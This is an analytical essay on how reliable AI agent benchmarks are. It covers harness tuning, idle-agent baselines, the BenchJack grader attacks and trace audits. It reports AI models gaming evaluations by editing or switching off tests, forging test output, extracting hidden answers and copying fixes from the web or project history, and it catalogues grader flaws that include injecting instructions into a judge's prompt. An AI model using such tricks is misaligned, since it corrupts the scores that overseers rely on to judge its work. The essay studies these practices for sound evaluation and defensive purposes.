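Held-out tasks are tasks that nobody uses during tuning, so a harness can't have been fitted to them individually. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let models improve a harness using 160 visible tasks, then scored it on 448 held-out tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the tasks throughout. Its average score rose from 29.7 to 46.3 when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the harness, and to 45.8 when Claude Opus 4.8 did. A set of harnesses that people built for the same kinds of task scored 47.5.

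The average gain of 16.6 points on unseen tasks is good evidence of more than memorised answers, but the starting point was very low. The original harness had no web-search tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one. Two of the five benchmarks in the average test search, and they account for about 13 of the 16.6 points. Scores on office tasks rose by only 3.2 points.

Huang and colleagues had also chosen tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher. This makes sense for measuring how well a model can improve harnesses, but the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary selection of tasks.

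Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, kept the test tasks on a separate server that the optimising model could not reach. The model could see detailed results on one set of tasks and only the average score on another, and it had a fixed number of trial runs. Because the starting scores differed, they measured the share of the possible improvement that each model achieved:

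$$g = \frac{S(\text{tuned}) - S(\text{seed})}{1 - S(\text{seed})}$$

Here *S* is the score on the hidden tasks, from 0 to 1, and the seed is the starting harness. Claude Opus 5 reached a *g* of 0.63 on OfficeQA, a test of answering questions from documents, by raising the score from 34% to about 76%. Its best *g* on Terminal-Bench was 0.29, a rise from 24% to about 46%. GPT-5.6 Terra made almost no improvement on Terminal-Bench. In most runs, the final score was lower than the best score visible to the optimising model during its search, so a developer who reports the visible score will usually overstate the gain.

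These harnesses also started out no better than the weakest open-source ones. Neither benchmark compares the tuned harness with using the same amount of computation for more attempts.

### What repeated attempts can do

Suppose a system solves a certain task half the time. If it may try three times, and a perfect checker picks out a correct answer whenever there is one, it fails only when all three attempts fail:

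$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^3 = 0.875$$

The pass rate on that task rises from 50% to 87.5% without any improvement in the model or its method. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and it applies to a single task, not to an average over tasks. A system that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 50%, but extra attempts would not raise its score.

A real checker raises the pass rate less than a perfect one because it sometimes accepts a wrong answer. If it accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones, and the system submits the first accepted answer, the pass rate is about 74%. If the checker can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, the rate stays at 50%.

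Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, used repeated attempts as the baseline that a tuned harness should beat. They matched computation by giving every method the same number of runs and the same feedback. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five rounds or attempts per method and the starting harness that Lin and colleagues used. The table gives average pass rates.

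| Method | Without the benchmark's tests | With the tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the starting harness | 68.2 | – |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolved across all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

In the first column, the model had to judge its own work. Choosing the best of five separate attempts this way added about four points, compared with about 14 when the choice was based on the benchmark's tests. Most of the benefit of repeated attempts therefore depended on a checker that a customer would not normally have.

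On average, the evolved harness did not beat either kind of repeated attempt, but the results varied by model. With the tests available, it solved more tasks than five separate attempts for GPT-5.4 (89.3% against 87.1%) and far fewer for GPT-5.4 mini (64.6% against 74.1%). The paper also reports 69.7% for the evolved harness on a single attempt, against 82.0% for five separate attempts. I don't think that comparison is fair, because the tests are used to select the best answer only for the five attempts.

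Wang, Zhu and colleagues also split the benchmark into 45 tasks for tuning, ten for choosing a harness and 34 for testing. The average score on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after tuning. This is evidence against a large general gain, but each test task is worth about three percentage points, so a modest gain could easily have gone unnoticed. They also ran a reduced version of the method, with half as many rounds as Lin and colleagues used and without a component that looked up ideas from existing harnesses.

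Harness evolution did much better on games. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover, letting Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its harness as it played raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same limit on actions. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agent was supposed to adapt to the particular game, and its feedback came from playing. The results support giving agents tools to adapt as they work, but they don't show that a harness tuned on some games would help with others.

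### More reliable or more capable

A clear advantage of a tuned harness over repeated attempts is that a customer may need to pay for only one attempt per task. But the gain from tuning may come mostly from solving more often the tasks that the original harness could already solve. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested for this by running the original and tuned harnesses up to 128 times per task.

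On LawBench, where the system predicts the charges in legal cases, tuning raised the single-attempt score of the open model GPT-OSS-20B by 25 points, to 16 points above the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in the original harness. When each system had 64 attempts and needed only one success, tuning added just three points, and the larger model was four points ahead. The smaller model had become more reliable on cases it could already solve, which helps users but is weak evidence that it could solve harder ones.

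On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, tuning the harness sometimes let the model answer questions it couldn't answer before. One question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness used its second search to repeat the question and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The tuned harness searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly 122 times. Searching for a newly found name is a better general method than repeating the question. But on the hardest questions, the model still did worse in the tuned harness than a larger model did in the original one.

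### What held-out tasks can miss

Held-out tasks detect fitting only if they lack the features that the harness exploits. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found such a feature in LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test. In 21 of the 35 questions used for tuning, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. The option making this statement was the right choice all 21 times. Three different tuning methods detected this pattern and produced instructions for the agent to choose that option.

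The held-out questions had the same flaw. With one tuned harness, a model with 0.8 billion parameters correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that included that option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its held-out score therefore came mostly from a trick rather than from improved mathematics.

To separate such cases, Ding and colleagues made two more versions of the harness for each experiment. One was the original harness with as much computation as the tuned one used. The other was the tuned harness with any shortcuts they had detected switched off. The total gain then splits into three parts:

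$$\underbrace{S_{\text{tuned}} - S_{\text{no shortcuts}}}_{\text{fitting}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{more computation}} - S_{\text{original}}}_{\text{computation}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{no shortcuts}} - S_{\text{more computation}}}_{\text{remainder}}$$

Across the 21 experiments with a statistically significant gain, fitting accounted for 54% of it on average and computation for 14%. Averaging their results separately for each benchmark gives a very different picture from the overall figures:

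| Benchmark | Experiments | Fitting | Computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (generating varied ideas) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% mostly reflects two benchmarks with easily exploited patterns. On ALFWorld, one tuned harness became a 503-line program that solved every tuning task without calling the model. As with the script in ComtradeBench, its perfect score contains no information about the model.

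The large remainder on SWE-bench Verified is only an upper limit on general improvement, because it includes gains from any undetected shortcuts. In two of those five experiments, the tuned harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks, even though the method attributed none of the gain to fitting. A careful evaluation needs both to test on held-out tasks and to look for shortcuts, because the two checks catch different problems.

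### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Tuned harnesses also exist outside programming. In 2025, Microsoft introduced MAI-DxO, a harness for medical diagnosis that has one model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a list of likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested the orchestrator on 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The orchestrator began with a short summary and had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. A second model held the case file and revealed only what the orchestrator asked for. The researchers also ran the same models with just a short prompt to show what the orchestrator added.

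| System | Correct diagnoses | Estimated medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, lower-cost version | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

OpenAI's o3 with just a short prompt was nearly four times as accurate as physicians. Microsoft's headline figure, four times as accurate, was for o3 with the MAI-DxO orchestrator. The orchestrator's main contribution to o3 was either a 70% cut in medical costs at about the same accuracy, or seven more points of accuracy at a slightly lower cost. The average gain across models from several companies was 11 points, so some other models gained more accuracy than o3.

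The costs include visits and tests but not computing. A panel of five roles probably generates much more text than a short prompt, and MAI-DxO can also combine several of the model's answers, so some of the extra accuracy may come from more computation. Nori and colleagues sensibly kept the 56 newest cases hidden during development. But no whole number of cases out of 56 gives 79.9%, so the headline scores probably cover all 304 cases, including those available for tuning.

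The work appeared in *Science* in October 2026, with scores of 83% on the complex cases and 80% on a separate set from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test was a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), the results depended strongly on the underlying model, and the orchestrator added little in emergency cases. Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It is also working with Mayo Clinic on a model built specifically for healthcare, according to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*. Some of what the orchestrator did may therefore move into the model.

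### When tuning benefits users

People usually defend tuning as real engineering. Customers buy the model and harness together, so a better harness benefits them just as a better model would. This defence is right when the gain holds up on new tasks and the developer states what the harness costs to run. The new tasks should come from a different source than the benchmark's, since tasks from the same source may share its flaws.

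Few of the results above meet both conditions. *Agentic Harness Engineering* meets both for its 12% saving in tokens, but not for its seven-point gain in accuracy. The gains in *Evo-Bench* and *HarnessOpt-Bench* persisted on held-out tasks, but neither paper shows how much of them the same computation could have produced without tuning. LangChain's tests meet neither condition, although its customers may well benefit from an agent that checks its own work.

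Scores from a tuned harness can mislead anyone who compares models, even if the harness helps users. LangChain also ran Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of its harness and got 59.6%, about seven points below GPT-5.2-Codex's final score. Trivedy attributes the gap to LangChain not having run the same rounds of improvement with Claude. Someone who saw only the two scores would probably conclude that GPT-5.2-Codex was the better model.

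## Testing the grading code with submissions that do no work

People who compare harnesses and models mostly accept the grader's scores without checking them. A simple way to check a grader is to have it score a submission that contains no work. The score should be zero, or the guessing rate on a multiple-choice test. If it is higher, an agent can get that score without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. A no-work submission is a different kind of baseline from the script that almost topped ComtradeBench, which did the work correctly without a model.

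*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested three benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers, using a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant text in reply to every question. The null model achieved top-ranked results, with an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a correction for answer length, and scores of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench.

### An idle agent on tau-bench

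Agents can fail to do any work in more ways than a chatbot can. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on tau-bench. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that sent the customer all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Both scored higher on the airline tasks than the GPT-4o agent in the original tau-bench paper, which passed about 35%. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025), the agent that did nothing also beat OpenAI's o3-mini.

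This happens because some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. If the agent doesn't have to give the customer any particular facts either, silence gets the same score as a reasoned refusal. The agent that sends all the data passes a few more tasks because its messages include the required facts.

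It would be wrong to subtract 38 points from every airline score, because a good agent passes the same tasks by refusing properly. But the baseline does limit what a score can tell us. Let *s* be an agent's score and *b* the share of tasks that the idle agent passes. The agent's pass rate *r* on the other tasks must lie in this range:

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-b}{1-b}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{s}{1-b}\right)$$

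The range is 0 to 57% for GPT-4o's score of 35.2%, and 26% to 87% for Claude Opus 4.1's score of 54% on HAL's airline leaderboard. Only results for individual tasks can narrow these ranges.

OpenAI's o3 scored 20% on the same leaderboard, 18 points below the idle agent. It therefore failed at least nine tasks that it would have passed by doing nothing, presumably because it changed bookings it should have left alone. So the impossible requests can expose mistakes by an agent that tries to help, but they can't detect an agent that does nothing. Repeating the runs makes the idle agent look even better. It passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^*k* stays at 38% for any *k*, while a real agent's falls.

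### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues drew on cases like this to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test, and the grader should pass a run if and only if the agent solved the task. When they applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, seven violated the first condition and seven violated the second.

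One item covers whether a benchmark's makers report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. This test takes almost no effort to run, but only GAIA got credit for it, because its paper includes results for a plain search engine.

Suspiciously good results can also expose a fault. In trials of CVE-Bench, where agents attack websites, the agents kept succeeding at one type of attack. It turned out that they could reach the target server through an internal network, without going through the website. After that route was closed, success rates fell by 10%.

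The checklist's results depend on how hard the person filling it in looks for problems. Zhu and colleagues recorded no vulnerabilities in the code of SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench or OSWorld, but a year later an automated attacker scored nearly 100% on all three.

### BenchJack

That attacker was BenchJack, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) presented in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* It is a coding agent, Claude Code in the reported experiments, with instructions to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. It works in three stages:

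1. Reconnaissance: it reads the benchmark's code, finds the grader and maps every point where the agent's output reaches it.
2. Flaw scan: it checks the code against a list of eight known kinds of flaw, with help from ordinary security-scanning tools, and records which tasks each flaw affects.
3. Exploit construction: it writes an attack, runs it, studies the tasks where it failed and tries again.

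The rules are meant to exclude attacks that a model could not carry out in a real test. BenchJack must start the benchmark the official way, with its default agent or a minimal one, and may not alter the benchmark before the run. The attack may use only information and actions available to a model during the run. However, BenchJack reads the grader's source code while preparing the attack, which a model under test usually can't do.

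The table's middle column gives the number of tasks the first attack passed. The last column gives the number a new attack passed after another agent had repaired the benchmark.

| Benchmark | First attack | New attack after one repair |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 |
| FrontierSWE (very long programming tasks) | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
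| SkillsBench (coding skills) | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 |
| NetArena (managing computer networks) | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 |
| AgentBench (a mixture of tasks) | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 |

The first attacks got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. AgentBench was the exception because it uses several graders, and the attack broke only the one for database questions. On SWE-bench Verified, the submitted fix contained nine lines of attack code that changed how the testing software reported its results.

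Two of the scores depend on questionable methods. The WebArena attack also answered the benchmark's calls to its judging model, which a model being tested can't normally do. The MLE-bench attack downloaded the original competition data, although BenchJack's published instructions forbid downloading files to cheat. MLE-bench gives its agents internet access, so a model could have done the same.

News reports from April 2026 give different figures from the paper's because they describe an earlier blog post about eight benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) lists 73% for OSWorld, where the paper reports 100%. It also lists about 98% for GAIA, which is not one of the paper's ten benchmarks.

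### Eight causes

Wang, Li and colleagues sort the flaws by cause, based on earlier incidents in which models had gained points without doing the task.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change what the grader uses | Terminal-Bench ran its tests in the container where the agent had administrator rights |
| The answers are within the agent's reach | NetArena's public code includes 5,000 questions with their answers |
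| The grader runs the agent's output as code | AgentBench did this with some database answers |
| A judging model can mistake the agent's answer for instructions | WebArena put the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it began and ended |
| The grader matches text too loosely | On WebArena, a reply that lists hundreds of numbers passes many counting questions |
| Some path through the grader skips the real check | OSWorld passed about 30 tasks for any agent that declared them impossible |
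| The grader relies on results that the agent can change | FrontierSWE read the final score from a folder that the agent could write to |
| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | AgentBench gave one container control over the machine that hosted it |

BenchJack's count of 219 flaws includes everything the scan found, whether or not it led to a working attack. Many affect a single task and would barely change a score. Others, usually including unneeded permissions, only make a different flaw easier to exploit. The boundaries between the classes of flaw are also loose. For example, the paper classifies the main flaw in SWE-bench Verified under a shared environment in one place and under changeable results in another.

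The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how easily an agent could cheat on it. Shared environments accounted for relatively few of the findings, but one such flaw usually exposes every task. Shared environments and results that could be changed were the most common basis for the successful attacks.

### Repairing the graders

The repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, it passed more than two thirds of the tasks on six of the ten benchmarks. On most of those six, the agent still controlled something that produced the evidence used for grading.

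The repair to Terminal-Bench put a secret random code around the test output to stop the agent from forging it. However, the agent still had administrator rights over the program that ran the tests, so it could make that program print false results between the genuine codes. The repair to SWE-bench Pro worked much better because it moved the reading of results out of the agent's container, cut off the network and made the grader's working folder read-only. The agent could still add files to the software project, but this let it fake the results only on some Python projects.

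FrontierSWE's second result of 17 out of 17 is less informative. The researchers could not download the benchmark's real software images and used minimal substitutes, so several test scripts stopped before they reached the repaired code. Where the repaired code did run, the agent also had another way to win.

Wang, Li and colleagues then alternated attacks and repairs for three rounds on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of tasks open to attack fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. They describe this as a fall from near 100%, which is true of three of the benchmarks, but AgentBench started at 33%. The first repairs had worked best on these four benchmarks, so the result can't be generalized to the other six. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further attacks. Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, and a different attacker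 might find attacks it missed.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) used a similar loop and found that leading models could cheat on 16% of 1,968 command-line tasks under realistic constraints. That figure is probably a better guide than BenchJack's near-perfect scores to how often a model could cheat during a test, although the tasks and attackers differ. Repairs stopped all the attacks tried on one level of KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors. On Terminal-Bench, repairs reduced the success rate of known attacks only from 50% to 39%, and of attacks without hints from 39% to 17%.

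### Whether published scores depend on these flaws

BenchJack's results show that an agent can get a high score on these benchmarks with no ability at the tasks, but not that any vendor's score came about this way. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether leading models use such attacks in ordinary runs, and that some of the attacks might be hard for a model to devise. An agent that used the SWE-bench Verified attack every time would pass all 500 tasks, so an agent with a reported score of 80% did not do that, though some of its passes could still come from shortcuts.

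In *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user Anon84, a commenter called mzelling argued that benchmarks have always depended on trust, since a dishonest vendor can train on the test data. On this view, the finding that an agent can falsify its score if it controls the computer that records it is no surprise. The more interesting question is whether agents do so when nobody has set them up to.

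Another commenter, _cs2017_, questioned the earlier blog post's claim that the FieldWorkArena grader accepts any answer. If the leaderboard used that code, the commenter argued, almost every agent on it would score close to the maximum, and they don't, so the flaw is probably in code that nobody uses for published results. This is a good objection, and it applies to any audit of a public grader, because vendors often run a modified version. An OpenAI employee added that the company blocks searches for answers, closes loopholes and reads outputs for unexpected tricks, and that it could report higher scores if it stopped.

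These checks probably remove a lot of cheating at the largest companies, but customers can't inspect them, and smaller vendors may not have them. They also miss problems. Kang argues that even leading laboratories and billion-dollar companies have overlooked errors in benchmarks.

A bigger weakness of relying on trust is that an honest vendor can still publish an inflated score if its model took a shortcut that nobody noticed. The US standards agency NIST cites researchers who had already seen models modify tests or scoring code during evaluations. Graders therefore need to withstand this behaviour even when every vendor is honest.

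### Partly correct work

A grader can give an empty submission no credit and the benchmark's reference solution full marks, yet still misgrade everything in between. Many real runs fall there, because agents often do part of a task or do all of it with a mistake.

Repairs aimed at empty submissions can make grading worse. OSWorld includes some impossible tasks, and the original grader passed any agent that declared them impossible. The repaired grader also requires at least three other actions first. BenchJack got past it by waiting three times before declaring the task impossible, while an honest agent that recognized this immediately would now fail. Another repair changed how OSWorld compares text. Near misses used to earn partial credit, but now an answer must be at least 95% similar to the correct one. Whether a near miss deserves credit depends on the task, and testing with submissions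 that do no work can't determine that.

MLE-bench's repaired grader has a similar problem. It awards a gold medal only for a score above the threshold, whereas a tie used to be enough. In one competition the threshold is the maximum score, so a perfect submission now gets silver. The paper counts this among the repairs that worked because it denied BenchJack a gold medal, but it would also deny one to an honest competitor with a perfect score.

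A repair can make the grader reject legitimate solutions, so the obvious safeguard is to rerun honest agents after each one. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* reports that its repairs preserved the performance of agents that tried to solve the tasks. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), a judging model checks before the repair whether each successful attempt was a cheat, so that the loop doesn't repair the grader in response to a legitimate solution.

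Human review and a search for ways to cheat can both miss tests that are too lenient towards incomplete work, and an empty submission cannot reveal them. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had about three hours of human review per task, and its makers also set an agent to look for ways to cheat. For *every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Claude Opus 4.5 then reviewed the tests and flagged 15 tasks. The post's writer judged two of the warnings mistaken and could not assess three others, which leaves ten tasks with real problems. In one of them, the reference solution breaks the instructions by accepting some internet addresses with extra zeros, and the tests never try such an address. An agent that made the same mistake would pass.

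## Reading the recorded runs for leaked or copied answers

Investigators read the traces to find out whether the agents behind published scores passed without doing the work. They look for harness leaks, where the harness supplies the answers, and model shortcuts, where the model bypasses the task on its own.

The two faults spoil different comparisons. A harness leak offers the same help to every model in that harness, while a shortcut helps only the models that take it. Suppose a harness leaks the answers to a share ℓ of the tasks, those tasks are as hard as the rest, and every model copies what it gets. A model with an honest pass rate of *s* then scores

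$$s + \ell(1 - s)$$

If the harness leaks 35% of the answers, a model that would otherwise score 30% scores 54.5%, and one that would otherwise score 70% scores 80.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 26, but the better model still ranks first. Neither score is comparable with one from another harness. A shortcut can distort comparisons within a single harness even more, because a weaker model that takes it can outscore a stronger model that solves the tasks.

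### Hidden tests and answers in leaderboard submissions

A single leaderboard submission can include hundreds of long traces. Stein and colleagues (April 2026) built Meerkat, a tool that groups similar traces into clusters and then has an agent search the clusters for signs of cheating. Looking across traces helps because a file that appears in hundreds of runs may look like ordinary setup in any one of them.

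On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Stein and colleagues found that Pilot, an agent from the company QuantFlow, had loaded the hidden tests in 415 of 429 traces. A model can use the tests to see exactly what the grader will check, even though they aren't solutions. ForgeCode led the leaderboard with 81.8%, but in its traces they found answers in the instruction files that the agent reads before it starts work. Their rescoring lowered ForgeCode's score to about 71.7% and moved it from first place to 14th.

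They found a larger leak on HAL's leaderboard for USACO, a set of problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. The harness had put full solutions into the prompt for 107 of the 307 problems (35%). The leak could therefore have raised a model's score by at most 35 percentage points, and by less if the model could already solve some of those problems.

The Terminal-Bench team has published an account of what went wrong on its leaderboards. The explanations below come from the developers, as the team reports them.

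| Submission | What the team found | Developer's explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1, from OpenBlock (Terminal-Bench 1.0) | Changed time limits | Did not know that this was cheating | Resubmitted soon after |
| OB-1, from OpenBlock | Encrypted solutions inside the agent's program file | A public apology | Removed |
| Pilot, from QuantFlow | Setup code that uploaded each task's tests | An accidental leftover from its automated testing code | Removed, with an invitation to resubmit |
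| ForgeCode | Solutions downloaded from the internet into the instruction file | None reported | Affected runs rescored to zero |

Traces can't show whether a developer meant to cheat. A tests folder uploaded by mistake leaves the same record as one uploaded on purpose, and it makes the score just as unreliable.

ForgeCode is also hard to classify. According to the Terminal-Bench team, the agent fetched solutions from the internet while writing an instruction file. On this account, a model took a shortcut and the harness then passed the result along, which is why the answers in the file look like a harness leak. The team lists the case under cheating but applied the penalty its new rules set for reward hacking.

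Before this came out, people had attributed ForgeCode's score to excellent harness design. Tensorlake's *ForgeCode* (2026) notes that the agent reached 81.8% with both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and credits the harness with work that the models weren't doing. A very good harness would produce the same high score with both models, but a harness that supplies answers can too, and the scores alone don't distinguish the two cases.

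The team's new rules for Terminal-Bench 2.0 separate the two faults much as this section does. If a model exploits a loophole, the run scores zero. If the submitter alters the benchmark to gain an advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks, the team removes the whole submission and decides case by case whether the organisation may return. Submitters must provide a trace for every passing run, and a judge agent will read them all. The team promised to open-source the judge so that developers can check their runs before submitting, and it lets them challenge the judge's findings.

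A model can also introduce a leak on its own. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models had to write agents that would do well on a hidden test set. During an ordinary development run, GPT-5.3-Codex extracted the correct answers from the evaluation system without being told to. A company that lets a model tune its harness could publish a score based on leaked answers without anyone there knowing.

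### Answers fetched during the test

Benchmarks like SWE-bench take their tasks from bugs that someone has already fixed. If the agent's copy of the project includes the project's later history, that copy contains the fix. The fix is usually on the public web as well.

The developer of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model, first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The developer had published the model's traces, and outsiders who read them saw the model looking up future changes to the code. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developer had used outdated software images that exposed those changes, and got 76.2% when it repeated the test in the official environment. The correction moved the model from four points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 to one point below it.

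Cases like this fall between a leak and a shortcut because the test's setup made the answers accessible, but the model had to retrieve them. In a similar case, *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark built on workplace messages and real code, gave agents an access token during development for a private repository that also held the reference answers. A few agents went straight to the repository and copied them. Any model in such a setup has the same opportunity, but how much it gains depends on how often it looks for the answers.

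The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, searched the records of its own evaluations in 2025 and found few successful cases:

- On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that end in a secret string, GPT-5 found an online walkthrough or the string itself three times, and o3 did so once.
- On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix.
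- On the same tasks, o4-mini passed five with changes that satisfied the tests without really fixing the problem. In one, it simply switched off the check that was failing.
- On CVE-Bench, several models achieved the required effect without using the intended security flaw. GPT-4o, for example, sent a server endless random data until it stopped responding.

Two cases in 498 tasks would change a score by less than half a point. Attempts were much more common than successes. Every model CAISI tested tried to guess at least one Cybench answer string, but none guessed correctly. Several edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which didn't affect their scores because the grader restores the tests before running them. CAISI also found that its own harness leaked a Cybench answer through a configuration file the agents could access.

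CAISI, part of NIST, counts a run as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, even if the model broke no stated rule or didn't understand that it was doing wrong. This is the right definition for judging a score, though not a model's character. CAISI had not told models in its prompts that they couldn't look up Cybench walkthroughs, but a loophole still puts models that stick to the spirit of the task at a disadvantage.

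### Cursor's sealed reruns

A year later, copying was no longer rare for some models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 study by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer. An auditing agent read 731 traces of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, at the model's highest reasoning setting. The auditor saw the problem and the trace, but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, Opus had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Across all the traces, Opus had found the fix on the web in 57% and in the project's history in 9%.

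Cursor then reran the models in a sealed environment. It removed the project's history until grading and blocked the internet, except for sites that supply software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point. The table gives results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in several programming languages.

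| Model and reasoning setting | Standard | Sealed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Composer beats both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in the standard environment and loses to both in the sealed one, so the shortcut changed the order of the models. It also exaggerated the progress from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, which is almost 15 points in the standard environment but only six in the sealed one.

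Sealing the environment also removes legitimate help, such as online documentation, so some of each drop may have nothing to do with copying. The tiny drop for Opus 4.6 suggests that losing this help lowers scores only slightly, at least for a model that uses it as rarely as Opus 4.6 did. Cursor has a commercial interest here, since it promotes its own private benchmark as the alternative. But it also reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and advised against relying on that model's standard score.

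Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models copy far more often. That fits the three Claude models, but the GPT models showed no such increase, and a later Claude model doesn't fit the trend either. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro with internet access. The model contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%), and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was working on. The two studies used different instructions and setups, which may explain much of the difference between 57% and 5%. Cursor found that models tried to copy more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

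### Why copied passes need a clean rerun

Counting every copied pass as a failure can make a corrected score far too low, as Cursor's figures show. If Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of tasks and copied the fix in 63% of those passes, it passed about 55% of all tasks with a copied fix. Counting those as failures would leave it with about 32%, but it scored 73.0% in the sealed rerun. Apparently, it could have worked out most of the answers it copied.

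Dan and colleagues report a similar proportion. A leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, or about two thirds. The other 114 are a better estimate of how many passes copying added than the full 351.

Dropping the copied runs from the total can make the score too high. Agents may search for answers mostly on tasks they find hard, and the remaining tasks would then be easier than the full benchmark. Terminal-Bench instead set some of ForgeCode's runs to zero. The penalty was reasonable, but the resulting score probably understates what the agent could do without the answers.

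Some results change for other reasons when researchers rerun a benchmark with its leaks blocked. Dan and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark, in which one model lost 186 passes and gained 15 after the researchers blocked the leaks. Blocking a leak can't help a model that was using it, so the 15 gains probably reflect ordinary variation between runs or the researchers' other repairs. Some of the 186 losses will have the same causes, so the net loss of 171 is a better measure of the leaks' effect.

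### Nine HAL configurations

Most published scores have neither a full audit of their traces nor a clean rerun. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, worked out what we can still conclude about them. They distinguish three channels by which answers can reach a system:

- Training exposure: the tasks and their solutions were public and old enough to be in the model's training data.
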